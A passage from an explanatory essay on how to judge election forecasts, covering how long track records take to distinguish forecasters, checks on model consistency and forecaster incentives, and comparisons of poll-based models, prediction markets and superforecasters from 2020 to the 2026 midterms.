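| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The 75% row matches FiveThirtyEight's record from 2008 to 2020, when its favorite won three of four elections. After one election, a forecaster with that accuracy has only a 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% chance of being ahead of the coin-flipper and a 12.5% chance of being behind. Otherwise they are tied.

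Telling two good forecasters apart takes far longer. Suppose the favorite's true chance is 89% in every election, and one forecaster always says 89% while a rival always says 85%. Grimmer and colleagues found that the better forecaster needs 2,588 years, or 647 elections, to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score. A rough calculation shows why. The Brier score rewards whichever number is closer to the actual frequency of wins, so 89% beats 85% only if favorites have won more than 87% of the time. Over T elections, that frequency typically strays from 89% by

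√(0.89 × 0.11 / T)

and 1.645 times this amount has to fit into the gap of two percentage points between 89% and 87%, which happens when T is about 660.

An obvious answer is that every presidential election is really 51 contests, counting the District of Columbia, so a forecaster builds up a record much faster. Grimmer and colleagues reply with a formula. If a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections, the variance of the measured accuracy (how far it is likely to stray from the forecaster's real accuracy) is

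Var = σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

Here σ² is the variance for a single call, and ρ is the correlation between being right in one state and in another in the same year. More states shrink the left-hand term, but only more elections can reduce the right-hand term, which does not contain N.

If the calls for 50 states in one election have a correlation ρ of 0.5, the variance of their average is σ²(0.5/50 + 0.5) = 0.51σ². The average of n independent calls has a variance of σ²/n, so the 50 states are equivalent to 1/0.51, or about two, independent calls. Using some 3,000 counties instead would not help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also two. These results depend on ρ, which Grimmer and colleagues do not estimate. If ρ were 0.1, the 50 states would be equivalent to between eight and nine independent calls.

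They also ran a more realistic test. They took FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, simulated state-by-state results from it for 1,000 elections in a row, and repeated this 40,000 times to see how long the model, correct by construction, would take to reliably outscore its rivals. When they scored the forecasts on state probabilities, it took 84 years to beat The Economist's model, 88 to beat PredictIt's prices, and 56 to beat even FiveThirtyEight's own 2016 forecast, which was four years out of date. When they scored the forecasts on the size of their errors in predicting electoral votes, it still did not reliably beat The Economist's model after 4,000 years.

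The existing record has not settled the main dispute among forecasters, whether to rely on polls or on fundamentals such as economic growth. Grimmer and colleagues found that from 2008 to 2020, poll-based forecasts missed the two-party vote by 0.9 points on average and fundamentals forecasts by 1.0. The comparison gives the fundamentals forecasts a slight advantage, because the researchers averaged at least ten of them each year before scoring them, which cancels out some of the individual errors.

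### Replies from the forecasters

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on The Economist's model, accepted much of this in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts* (2024), but he objected to scoring forecasts only on who won and not on the margin. A model that correctly predicts a landslide, as a good one could have in 1984, shows more skill than a coin flip that happens to pick the winner.

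Judging forecasts by vote share makes it much easier to tell a good forecaster from a naive one, but only when elections are lopsided. From 1948 to 1996, always forecasting an even split of the two-party vote would have missed by about 6 points (as a root mean square, which gives more weight to large misses). A forecaster who typically misses by 2 points would need only about three such elections to have a 95% chance of looking better than the even-split guess, if the misses are independent and follow bell curves. From 2000 to 2024, however, the even-split guess missed by only about 2 points, so the same forecaster would have had no advantage on the national vote. Gelman concedes that if future elections are all as close as those of 2016 and 2020, national forecasts are not much better than coin flips.

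Scoring forecasts on vote share also shortens the time needed to compare two serious models. In September 2020 The Economist forecast about 54% for Biden, give or take 2 points, and FiveThirtyEight forecast about 53%, give or take 3. If those were the true sizes of their errors, the more precise model would need about 18 elections, or 72 years, to have a 95% chance of the better record. Models that use the same polls tend to make similar errors, which makes the difference between them easier to detect. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the wait falls to about eight elections, or 32 years. That is far less than 2,588 years, but still longer than most forecasting teams stay together.

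Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, also replied that a monkey throwing darts would not know that Wyoming always votes Republican and Connecticut always votes Democratic. One such mistake would hurt its score more than hedging in the close states could help. Counting the states therefore quickly shows that models beat monkeys, but it is weaker evidence that they beat an ordinary newspaper reader, who also knows about Wyoming. Morris suggested a better rival, a "smarter pundit" who expects each state to vote roughly as it did last time. Nearly all of a model's advantage over that pundit has to come from the swing states, where errors are most likely to move together.

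Forecasters can also point to their record in other contests. House and Senate races are useful because midterms test forecasts against a new national polling error between presidential elections. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill in these races transfers to presidential elections, which have difficulties of their own, and large numbers of congressional forecasts can make the evidence seem more plentiful than it is. FiveThirtyEight once published a calibration chart based on hundreds of thousands of predictions. Gelman and colleagues pointed out that these included a new forecast for the same race on every day of a campaign, and all came from a few election years.

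That leaves judging the method itself. Grimmer and colleagues accept that this can rule out psychics and "prescient barn animals", but they think theoretical disputes between serious forecasters are too subjective to settle without results. Gelman agrees that results will never pick a winner among reasonable forecasts. In *How to think about extremely unlikely events*, he and his Economist colleagues Morris and Heidemanns wrote that they thought their own model was better than FiveThirtyEight's but had no way of knowing for sure.

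Grimmer and colleagues are right about choosing between good models, but their title suggests broader ignorance than their numbers support. An extreme forecast can fail in a single night, as the 99% forecast for Clinton did in 2016. The long waits are also due to how rarely elections are held. A forecaster who gives the chance of rain every day would collect 647 forecasts in under two years. Because one day's weather is related to the next day's, the real wait would be somewhat longer, but still far short of a lifetime. A layperson can therefore expect much more of a track record in fields where questions resolve daily or weekly.

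Westwood, in his response to Gelman, doubts that being right in an earlier election is a sufficient reason to trust a forecaster. Many people deferred to FiveThirtyEight in 2016 because it had done well in 2008 and 2012, but two elections were too few to justify that much trust.

### Checking the parts against each other

We can test a forecast without an election result by checking whether its predictions make sense together. In October 2020 a reader of Gelman's blog pointed him to a file on FiveThirtyEight's website containing the results of its 40,000 simulated elections. The site kept its code secret, but the file let Gelman inspect the forecast thoroughly, as he described in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020).

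The model gave Trump about an 80% chance of winning Alaska. In the rare simulations in which he also won New Jersey, a Democratic stronghold, his chance in Alaska dropped to 58%. Stranger still, his votes in Washington State and Mississippi had a correlation of −0.42 across the simulations. He won Mississippi in 90% of the simulations in which he lost Washington, and in 31% of those in which he won Washington.

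Gelman objected that the uncertainty in an election forecast comes mostly from polling errors that could affect every state and from late swings in national opinion. News that Trump had carried Washington should therefore raise anyone's estimate of his chances in Mississippi. The forecast gave more plausible results for pairs of more similar states. Trump's chance of winning Pennsylvania was 6% in the simulations where he lost Wisconsin and 61% in those where he won it.

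Setting the correlations between states too low can make a model's state forecasts too uncertain, because the model then needs larger state errors to produce the same national error. In a simplified country of 50 equal states whose vote errors have correlation ρ, the national error is √((1 − ρ)/50 + ρ) times the error in a single state. A modeler who wants a national error of 3 points needs state errors of about 4 points if the correlation is 0.5, but nearly 9 points if it is 0.1. Gelman and colleagues suspected that something like this explained FiveThirtyEight's improbably wide range for Biden in Florida, from 42% to 60% of the two-party vote.

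Silver replied that his correlations came from detailed data and that the critics had not read his methodology. He thought the points they raised were "more debatable than wrong". He had some support from Gelman's readers, one of whom argued that an upset as unlikely as Trump winning New Jersey might have a purely local cause and so reveal little about other states. That argument reasonably defends a weak correlation but does little to justify a strongly negative one.

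The finding is also relevant to the long waits that Grimmer and colleagues calculated, because their simulated elections came from these same FiveThirtyEight maps. If the correlations between states were too low, each simulated election provided more independent evidence than a real one does, and the true waits are probably longer.

None of this proved that FiveThirtyEight's headline number was worse than The Economist's, because a model can make absurd predictions about New Jersey and still be more sensibly cautious about the presidency than its rival. The Economist's team also found faults in its own model by checking its predictions. When Morris fitted the model to the elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016, nearly 10% of state results fell outside intervals that should have missed only 5%, according to *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast*, and a couple of the misses were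 enormous. In *some challenges with existing election forecasting methods* (2023), Gelman judged that The Economist's forecast had tended toward overconfidence and that FiveThirtyEight's had not.

An odd correlation in a forecast's simulations is a reason for suspicion, though the absence of one is only weak reassurance. Few voters will open the simulation file, but they benefit if someone competent does. That requires the forecaster to publish the simulations but not necessarily the code.

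### Changes of mind

Another way to check a forecast is to watch how it changes over time. A forecaster who already knows that the forecast will probably rise next month should raise it today. Gelman and colleagues call this the martingale property. Today's forecast should equal the average forecast that the same forecaster expects to give later. Polls do not need to have this property. In the summer of 1988 Michael Dukakis led George H. W. Bush in the polls, but a well-informed political scientist could see that the lead would probably shrink, and a good forecast would have allowed for that in July.

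The property limits how much a probability should jump about. If a forecast starts at p and ends at 1 or 0 when the result is known, the squares of all its changes should add up, on average, to

p × (1 − p)

If a forecaster responds correctly to news, the squared changes in the forecast, up to the final result, add up on average to 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50% and 0.16 for one that starts at 80%. Suppose a commentator gives the Democrats an 80% chance of winning in June, 30% in August and 80% again in October. Those two changes of 0.5, squared, already add up to 0.5. Real shocks could produce swings like that in one campaign, but a commentator who makes them in every campaign is overreacting to the news.

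A layperson with a notebook could apply this test to a pundit who gave numbers. But the test is easy to pass. Someone who says 50% until election night passes with a single change of 0.5, whose square is exactly 0.25, without telling the public anything about who is likely to win.

Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the big 2020 models was designed to have the martingale property. The Economist's model used the latest economic figures without allowing for how they might change by November. Gelman and colleagues expect that allowing for this would have lowered the probability of winning that the model gave Biden early in the campaign.

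### What the forecaster stands to gain

Goldman's advice to look at interests is unusually practical here, because a forecaster's rewards can push the numbers in a predictable direction. Gelman and colleagues describe a "mechanic's incentive" to sound sure. Car owners prefer a confident diagnosis to "I don't know", so a mechanic who admits doubt loses the job to one who doesn't. Election forecasters have a similar incentive, because most readers want to know who will win, and being wrong often does an overconfident forecaster little harm. Sam Wang forecast a near-certain Clinton win, and The New York Times still published his explanation of the polls after the election.

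Other incentives push forecasters toward caution. A forecaster who gives an event a 95% chance may lose more reputation by being wrong than they would gain by being right. One member of the Economist team built a forecasting model for the 1992 election but did not do so for later ones, partly because "one bad-luck election could make us look like fools". Silver has said he prefers fairly conservative choices about unlikely outcomes. In FiveThirtyEight's published record for political forecasts, events given a 20% chance happened 14% of the time, and events given an 80% chance happened 88% of the time. One would expect this pattern from a cautious forecaster, although the record covers few elections. The site's sports forecasts, which carry less risk of public embarrassment, seem to have been well calibrated.

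A reader of Gelman's blog suggested, and Gelman agreed, that 60% is the ideal number for a forecaster to publish. If the favorite wins, the forecaster can claim to have called it, and if the favorite loses, the forecaster can say the race was practically a toss-up.

According to the economic theory that Gelman and colleagues review, competing forecasters drift toward the consensus when they want to protect a reputation for accuracy, but exaggerate whatever sets them apart when most of the attention goes to whoever comes first. News organizations want something new to report every day, but a good forecast hardly moves in most weeks, so they can end up reporting small daily changes in the chance of winning, which Gelman and colleagues regard as noise.

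A reader who knows these incentives can correct for them a little, for example by trusting a sudden 98% from a publicity-seeking commentator less than a 98% from someone who usually hedges. But the incentives are a poor guide to how large the correction should be.

### Whether a market price is a probability

Traders on a prediction market have the most direct incentive to be accurate, because they lose money when they are wrong. That is a reason to pay attention to the price, but it does not establish what the price measures.

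The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 how loose the connection between a market's price and its traders' beliefs can be. He imagined traders who disagree about how likely an event is, care only about their expected winnings, and stake their whole budgets. Those who think the event is more likely than the price implies spend everything on contracts that pay a dollar if it happens, and the rest spend everything on contracts that pay a dollar if it does not. If the first kind of contract costs π dollars, the second costs 1 − π. The two sides must hold equal numbers of contracts, which is possible only if the share of the money bet on the event is exactly π.

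A price of 60 cents therefore means that the people with 60% of the money think the chance is above 60%. It gives no information about how far above. At one extreme, they are all certain that the event will happen and everyone else puts the chance just below 60%, which makes the average belief 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. At the other extreme, they put the chance barely above 60% and everyone else thinks it is zero, which makes the average 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. In general, the average belief can lie anywhere between

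π² and 2π − π²

The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz answered that real traders do not bet everything they have on a small advantage. They studied traders who become more careful as their possible losses grow. In the simplest version, a trader values money by its logarithm, so that losing half of it hurts as much as doubling it pleases. A trader like that, with wealth y and a belief of q, buys

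x = y × (q − π) / (π × (1 − π))

contracts. Someone with $100 who believes in a 70% chance, and sees a price of 60 cents, buys about 42 contracts for $25. Manski's trader would have spent the whole $100. Purchases now grow with the strength of the belief, and when buying and selling balance, the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that with other plausible attitudes to risk the price usually stays close to the average.

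Their assumptions about traders seem more realistic than Manski's, so reading a price as the traders' average belief is a reasonable approximation. That average can still be wrong, and because it is weighted by wealth, one rich trader can move it a long way, as happened on Polymarket in 2024. Gelman and colleagues add that many political markets are thinly traded and that prices in different state markets may be inconsistent.

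The two theories lead to different readings of a disagreement between markets and models. During the 2020 campaign, prices put Biden's chance at 50% to 60%, while the poll-based models put it at 70% to 90%. On Manski's assumptions, a price of 60 cents is compatible with an average belief of 84%, so the traders' average belief might have matched the models' estimates. On Wolfers and Zitzewitz's assumptions, the traders thought Biden's chance was lower than the models' estimates. Gelman and colleagues thought that bettors might have been overreacting to Trump's surprise win in 2016, or might have been right to fear a polling error or a late swing that the models gave too little weight. Traders were also betting on the official count, which could leave out ballots that officials lost or rejected, whereas polls ask people how they mean to vote.

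## How models, markets and experts have scored on the same events

Even if a market price fairly summarizes what traders believe, a model may still be more accurate. The direct way to find out is to score both on the same events over the same days, so that neither looks better because its questions were easier. Researchers who have done this disagree about which is more accurate, partly because they studied different elections at different times before the vote.

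### Pundits, tournaments and early markets

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the superforecaster tournaments, had earlier run the best-known test of pundits. From the 1980s he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth rate would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts' probabilities scored worse than a rule that always gave each answer a one-in-three chance. A rule that cautiously extended the recent trend also beat them, and formal statistical models beat them by more.

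In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, experts forecast barely better on their own subject than on other people's. How they reasoned mattered more. "Hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted them more. Experts whom journalists often consulted were also more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. The experts were anonymous, so viewers can't use the book to decide which commentators to ignore, and many questions concerned events years away, which everyone forecasts badly. The book is still the strongest evidence for preferring even a crude statistical rule to a confident pundit.

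Some people forecast well from judgment, and Tetlock's later tournaments tried to identify them. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2016) used tournament data to compare a prediction market with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and a formula combines them. The two methods were equally accurate. Under both, small groups of proven forecasters beat larger ordinary crowds, so choosing skilled forecasters mattered more than having them trade.

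The first studies of election markets mostly compared them with polls, and the result depended on which of the two the researchers corrected for known faults. A poll measures current opinion and, unlike a market price, is not a forecast of the election result. A ten-point lead in July usually shrinks by Election Day, so reading it as a forecast makes polls look worse than they are. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are political markets really superior to polls as election predictors?*, discounted early leads and found that polls beat the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

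Market prices are biased because bettors tend to pay too much for long shots. The economist David Rothschild corrected for this when he compared Intrade's prices with FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for the 2008 elections. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were slightly more accurate than the raw prices, which were the only prices the public saw. The corrected prices were more accurate than the forecasts, especially early in the campaign and in races whose outcome was in doubt.

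Vaughan Williams and Reade (2015) scored polls, markets, experts and a statistical model over many American elections. Markets gave the most precise forecasts and improved as the vote approached. Expert opinion had some value, and the statistical model performed poorly by comparison. Vaughan Williams and Reade built that model themselves, so its results are little evidence about the models that professional forecasters publish.

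### 2020: a tie, and an average that beat both

In Sethi and colleagues' comparison of 2020 election forecasts, PredictIt was more accurate than The Economist's model early on and less accurate late, and the differences nearly canceled out. Over 13 battleground states and 216 days, the model's Brier score was 0.1523 and the market's was 0.1539. The model gave the losing candidate a high probability in Florida and North Carolina, while the market's probabilities were too close to 50% in Minnesota and New Hampshire.

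A simple average of the two forecasts scored 0.1499, better than either. On 87 of the 216 days, including each of the last 26, it beat both. This seems odd, since for any one state on any one day an average can never be the best of the three. The explanation is a piece of algebra. If M is the model's Brier score, K is the market's and D is the average squared gap between their forecasts, then

Brier score of the average = (M + K) / 2 − D / 4

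Suppose the model gives a candidate a 90% chance, the market gives 60%, and the candidate loses. Their squared-error penalties are 0.81 and 0.36, which average 0.585. Averaging the two forecasts gives 75%, with a penalty of 0.5625. That is lower by 0.0225, a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts (0.3² / 4). Squared error grows faster than the error itself, so averaging reduces the worse forecast's penalty by more than it raises the better one's.

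Averaging therefore always does at least as well as picking one of the two sources by the toss of a coin. It beats the model itself whenever

K − M < D / 2

Averaging the model's and the market's forecasts can score better than either alone, even if the market is the worse forecaster, as long as the two disagree enough. In 2020 the average scored 0.0032 better than the mean of their separate scores, which implies that the two forecasts typically differed by about 11 percentage points.

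The study included more than 2,800 forecasts from each source, but only 13 outcomes. If Biden had narrowly lost Wisconsin, where the model gave him a 97% chance, the model's penalty for that state would have risen from 0.001 to 0.94, and its average penalty across the 13 states that day would have risen by 0.07. A hypothetical trader who used the model to bet against PredictIt all year would have earned a double-digit return overall, with large profits in some states and large losses in others.

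### 2024: markets ahead where the money was

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) has the most detailed comparison for 2024. It averages each source's daily scores over about the last month of the campaign. Kalshi supplied some of the data, and the paper's main purpose is to answer critics of prediction markets.

| Source | Presidency | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House races |
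|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 races) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

The markets' clear lead in the presidential column comes from a single event, for which the large markets put Trump's chance at 57% to 60% and the models put it at 50% or 51%. The battleground column adds little, since the same polling error helped Trump win all seven states. The 19 Senate races are a better test because each party won some of them, and there FiveThirtyEight scored nearly the same as the markets.

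In the House races, FiveThirtyEight's model clearly did better than Kalshi. Kalshi opened those contracts six days before the vote, and traders put only $236,000 into all 24 of them, compared with $168 million on its two main presidential contracts. A trader who bet against Kalshi using FiveThirtyEight's House forecasts would have made 58 cents on the dollar, while the same strategy lost 92 cents on the dollar in the presidential race. Crane and Strumpf attribute the difference to the small sums at stake in the House contracts, which gave few skilled traders a reason to correct bad prices. They acknowledge that six days are too few to rule out the possibility that Kalshi's prices were just unusually poor that week.

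They also tested a common complaint, that the people who bet on elections don't resemble the people who vote in them. About 86% of Kalshi's election traders were men, and half were under 30. But traders who had made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris, so the crowd's politics would have pushed prices toward the losing candidate. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which side they bet on was unrelated to how their neighborhoods voted. An unrepresentative crowd can set a good price if the people trading the most money care more about profit than about their side.

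Sethi, Seager and colleagues' *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) covered a longer period, starting in early August, and a wider set of Polymarket contracts: the presidency, the popular vote, 15 states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races. There too, the models that beat the market did so in less visible races. The researchers scored the models by trading profit because a daily Brier score can reward a model's faults. In late August 2024, Silver's model marked down Harris's polls because it assumed a temporary boost from the Democratic convention. Trump's chance in the model rose for two weeks and then drifted back, a movement that no other model or market showed. Because Trump later won, the temporary rise improved the model's average Brier score, whereas a trader loses money on swings that others can predict.

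The test in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* covers only one election. In a post about the paper, Gelman, who had worked on The Economist's model, called this a "sample of size 1". His team had considered a different design for its 2024 model, and he was fairly sure it would have done better in the comparison. If one team's design choice can change the ranking, the ranking is weak evidence about models in general.

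### Economists, central banks and traders

Economic figures come out every month, so a forecaster's record builds up much faster in economics than in presidential politics. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), cited by Crane and Strumpf, found that Kalshi's prices predicted inflation and unemployment figures at least as accurately as Bloomberg's consensus of professional economists. Economists who are registered Republicans or otherwise affiliated with the party forecast higher growth when a Republican is president, and do so less accurately. Still, Kalshi's advantage was modest, and an average of many economists' forecasts is usually harder to beat than any one economist's.

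Experts with a good record may do better than the market. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's tournaments, compared its superforecasters with Polymarket in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*. The comparison covered interest-rate decisions by the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters' average score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159 (lower is better), and the superforecasters were ahead on 76% of days. However, those forecasts cover far fewer meetings, and Good Judgment sells its superforecasters' forecasts.

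### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won the House easily. They finished with 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Most forecasters had expected a smaller majority or none, so almost any source more optimistic about the Democrats than its rivals scored better.

On control of the House, everyone did well, because every source Morris tracked gave Democrats at least an 84% chance. The Senate separated them more:

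- Silver Bulletin (82%): 0.032
- FiftyPlusOne (79%): 0.043
- Polymarket (76%): 0.056
- Kalshi (75.5%): 0.060
- The Economist, VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ: between 0.13 and 0.23

The gap between the leading models and the markets provides very little evidence about which forecasts better. A Democratic majority was only 1.04 times as likely under FiftyPlusOne's forecast as under Polymarket's price. Morris also points out that his model's Senate control forecast beat both markets on all 95 days from August 1. But the model gave Democrats a higher chance than the markets throughout, so a single Democratic win decided nearly all of those daily comparisons.

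Individual races are a better test. In Senate races, FiftyPlusOne's forecasts were more accurate than Kalshi's prices on 94 of the 95 days and more accurate than Polymarket's on 92. In House races, market prices were slightly more accurate than the model over much of the summer, but the model became more accurate in the fall. Across six measures of accuracy, Morris ranked his own model second, behind Silver's.

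The New York Times independently compared prediction markets with election forecasts and found that for most of the campaign the markets "performed no better than election forecasts", as quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). The markets did better near Election Day, because the polls and forecasts had gone stale. Morris (2026) reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that the Times scored individual races from 90 days out and that his model had the best record over the whole cycle. He concedes that the markets beat it in the final days but thinks early accuracy matters more, because campaigns decide then where to spend. That is a fair point about campaigns, but a voter who looks at a forecast only on the last weekend should care more about accuracy in the final days.

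Human forecasters also did well in 2026. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared the two sources' forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. Alaska was still undecided when the company published the comparison, so it also gave scores for a loss by the Democrat, Mary Peltola. The scores above apply because the Associated Press called the race for her on November 17.

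Part of that lead came from Iowa, the only race where superforecasters and Polymarket favored different candidates. Superforecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek, who won, a 52% chance, and Polymarket gave him 43%. Had he lost, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. Superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats who won Ohio and Michigan, while Polymarket was closer to the result in Maine, Nebraska and Alaska. Both put the chance of a Democratic win in South Carolina at 30% or less.

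The firm also decided to publish after most of the results were known, and a company that sells forecasts has less reason to advertise a comparison it lost. The race-by-race figures look sound, but they are a small sample chosen by an interested party. The Kansas race is more informative than the average. A week before the vote, superforecasters gave the Democrat there a 52% chance of winning, while Polymarket gave 38%. By the eve of the election the market had risen to 53%, close to the superforecasters' earlier figure, and the Democrat won.

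### Does a market add anything to a model?

*When Do Prediction Markets Improve Election Forecasts?* (Rossbach, 2026) appears to contradict the Times, which found that markets were no better than forecasts early but more accurate at the end. Rossbach found that markets helped most early and least at the end. For a fixed set of Senate and governor's races from 2022 and 2024, he averaged market prices with forecasts from a model he built on polls and background data. Ninety days before the vote, averaging cut the model's Brier score by 28% in both years. At 30 days the cut was 5% in 2022 and 14% in 2024. On the day before the election, averaging made the forecast worse in 2022 and made little difference in 2024.

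Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the Times asked whether a price beat a model and Rossbach asked whether a price improved one. By the formula above, a market that is no more accurate than a model can still improve it if the two often disagree. If a model and a market each score 0.15 and typically differ by 20 percentage points, their average scores 0.14.

But that reduction is only 7%, far short of 28%. If Rossbach's model scored 0.15 at 90 days, an equally accurate market would typically have had to differ from it by about 41 points to produce a 28% cut, which is hard to believe. If the typical gap was 20 points, the market itself must have scored about 0.086. His figures therefore suggest that the market was well ahead of his model three months out in 2022 and 2024. The Times did not find such a lead in 2026.

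One likely reason for the difference is that Rossbach used a model of his own, while the Times scored professional forecasters. The gains he found were also larger in races with few polls, where a model has little data and traders may know something about the candidates. The years differ too. In 2026 the markets seem to have taken much of their information from the polls, so they would have had little to add to models that already used them. Two days before the vote, *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* (Croucher, 2026) reported the chance of a Democratic Senate as 69% on Kalshi and 72% on Polymarket, and cited several political scientists who said traders were largely reading the polls. *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* (Yglesias, 2026) had reached a similar view in September.

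The results for the final days are harder to reconcile. Since averaging raised the error on the eve of the 2022 election, the market must have been less accurate than Rossbach's model by then. *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022), a post on Gelman's blog, reports that the polls that year were very accurate, while market prices implied a Republican wave that never came, probably because bettors trusted the conventional wisdom that the party out of the White House does well. In 2026 the conventional wisdom was right, so the advantage that the Times found for markets at the end may come from traders using late news or from their assumptions happening to be correct that year. One midterm isn't enough to tell which.

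Rossbach's early gains have better support. They persisted when he removed the most influential races and when he changed his assumptions about polling error. A separate comparison with archived forecasts for 56 presidential contests showed the same pattern. But his panel contains only two election years.

### Where markets go wrong

Prediction markets got several elections wrong in 2026. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), listed elections in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin in which candidates with prices as high as 90% lost. Traders also appeared to have been wrong about Israel's next prime minister, and they still disagreed about who it would be three days after the polls closed.

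Three losses by favorites do not prove that prices were badly calibrated, since some favorites priced at 90% should lose and the Journal's list leaves out the favorites that won. Bettors were also not the only ones surprised by the result in Brazil. Financial markets fell sharply after Lula's victory, according to a headline on Political Wire's *Prediction Markets' Credibility 'On the Line' in Midterms* (2026). The Israeli case shows a different problem, because a price can stay unclear even after all the votes are counted if the winner depends on coalition talks.

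Prediction markets picked the winner in one of the two Texas Senate primaries in March 2026. Polls had Jasmine Crockett ahead of James Talarico for nearly the whole Democratic contest, but traders put her chance of winning below 40% within a week of her entering the race, and Talarico won. The same markets got the Republican primary wrong (Lovinger 2026, *Prediction Markets Picked Texas Democratic Primary Winner But Missed on GOP Race*).

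Thin trading is a more general weakness. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) describes a study of the 2024 markets by Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University, who urged news organizations to be careful with prices because markets with little trading are easier to manipulate. That advice matters more now that CNN and CNBC have agreed to show Kalshi's odds, because anyone who moves a price to make a candidate look like a winner can reach television viewers.

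Economists used to think attempts to manipulate a prediction market would fail quickly, because other traders could profit by betting against a distorted price. Past attempts, such as one in a market on the 1999 Berlin state elections, could not settle the question because nobody knows where the price would have gone without them. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a randomized experiment on Manifold, a site where people trade in a play currency that they could at the time convert into donations to charity. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose to push the price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5, or leave it alone. Each push cost at most 200 units of the currency, or about two dollars.

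The pushes still affected prices 60 days later. Other traders reversed part of the change, quickly in the first week and more slowly after that, but much less of it than the researchers had expected. Prices were harder to shift in markets with more traders and more activity, and where the forecasting site Metaculus also gave a probability for the question. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave similar results.

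Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence with a simple model of how traders learn. Each trader combines a private estimate with the current price:

new belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × old belief

Traders with a λ of 0 ignore the market price and bet against any price that looks wrong, while traders with a λ of 1 adopt whatever the price is, so a manipulated price never recovers. Even with λ at 0, a simulated market of 11 traders reversed only about 40% of a push from 50% to 55%, because the traders had limited money to bet. This implies that the more people trust a market's price, the easier it becomes to mislead them by manipulating it.

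The experiment is a limited guide to big elections. Its markets had 27 traders on average, and a 5-point push may persist because it looks plausible, while a 30-point jump might not. Traders on large exchanges also watch prices on other exchanges. In October 2024, while the French trader Théo was buying Trump contracts, Polymarket's average price for Trump was 59.5%, only 2.4 points above Kalshi's. Crane and Strumpf did not estimate how much of that gap he caused. If Kalshi traders were following Polymarket's prices, his effect was larger than the gap.

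### When each source did better

| Situation | What did better | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range political questions | Simple statistical rules, over individual experts | Fairly firm: tens of thousands of forecasts, but one research program |
| Months before an election | Markets in 2020, 2022 and 2024; neither in 2026 | Weak: a few elections, and the models differ |
| Last days of a campaign | Models in 2020 and 2022, markets in 2026, mixed in 2024 | Weak: the leader changes with the year |
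| Races with little betting | Models, in 2024 | Moderate: a plausible cause, but the evidence is from one election |
| Unusual news, such as a candidate's withdrawal | Markets | Moderate: a clear mechanism, but few cases |
| Two sources of similar skill that often disagree | Their average | Firm: the gain follows from arithmetic |

The pattern for unusual news fits what Gelman expects in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*. He expects markets to do better with one-of-a-kind information, such as the chance in July 2024 that Biden would drop out, and models to do better with a steady stream of numbers such as polls. People find it hard to judge how much one surprising Iowa poll should change a national forecast, but a model can calculate it. Gelman suggests starting from the market's odds and using the change in the models' forecasts to decide how far a new poll should shift those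 odds.

The table omits superforecasters because the comparisons that put them ahead of a public market in 2026 come from the company that sells their forecasts. The tournament research supports the broader claim that people with good records beat ordinary crowds. Pundits appear only in the first row because most of them never give a number anyone could score.

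## How people read a probability

An accurate forecast can still mislead people who misread it. Most people encounter a model's forecast as a single percentage, such as an 87% chance of winning. Researchers have tested how people interpret such numbers, mostly by giving different groups the same information in different forms.

### The same race as a chance and as a vote share

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, surveyed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel. Each person read about an imaginary Senate race between candidate A, who shared most of their views, and candidate B, who did not. They then saw a projection, supposedly by prominent statisticians, that gave A's expected share of the vote, A's chance of winning, or both. The vote shares ran from 45% to 55%, and the matching chances from 13% to 87%. Finally, people estimated both quantities for themselves.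 At the top of the range, the average answers were:

| What people saw | Vote share they expected for A | Chance of winning they gave A |
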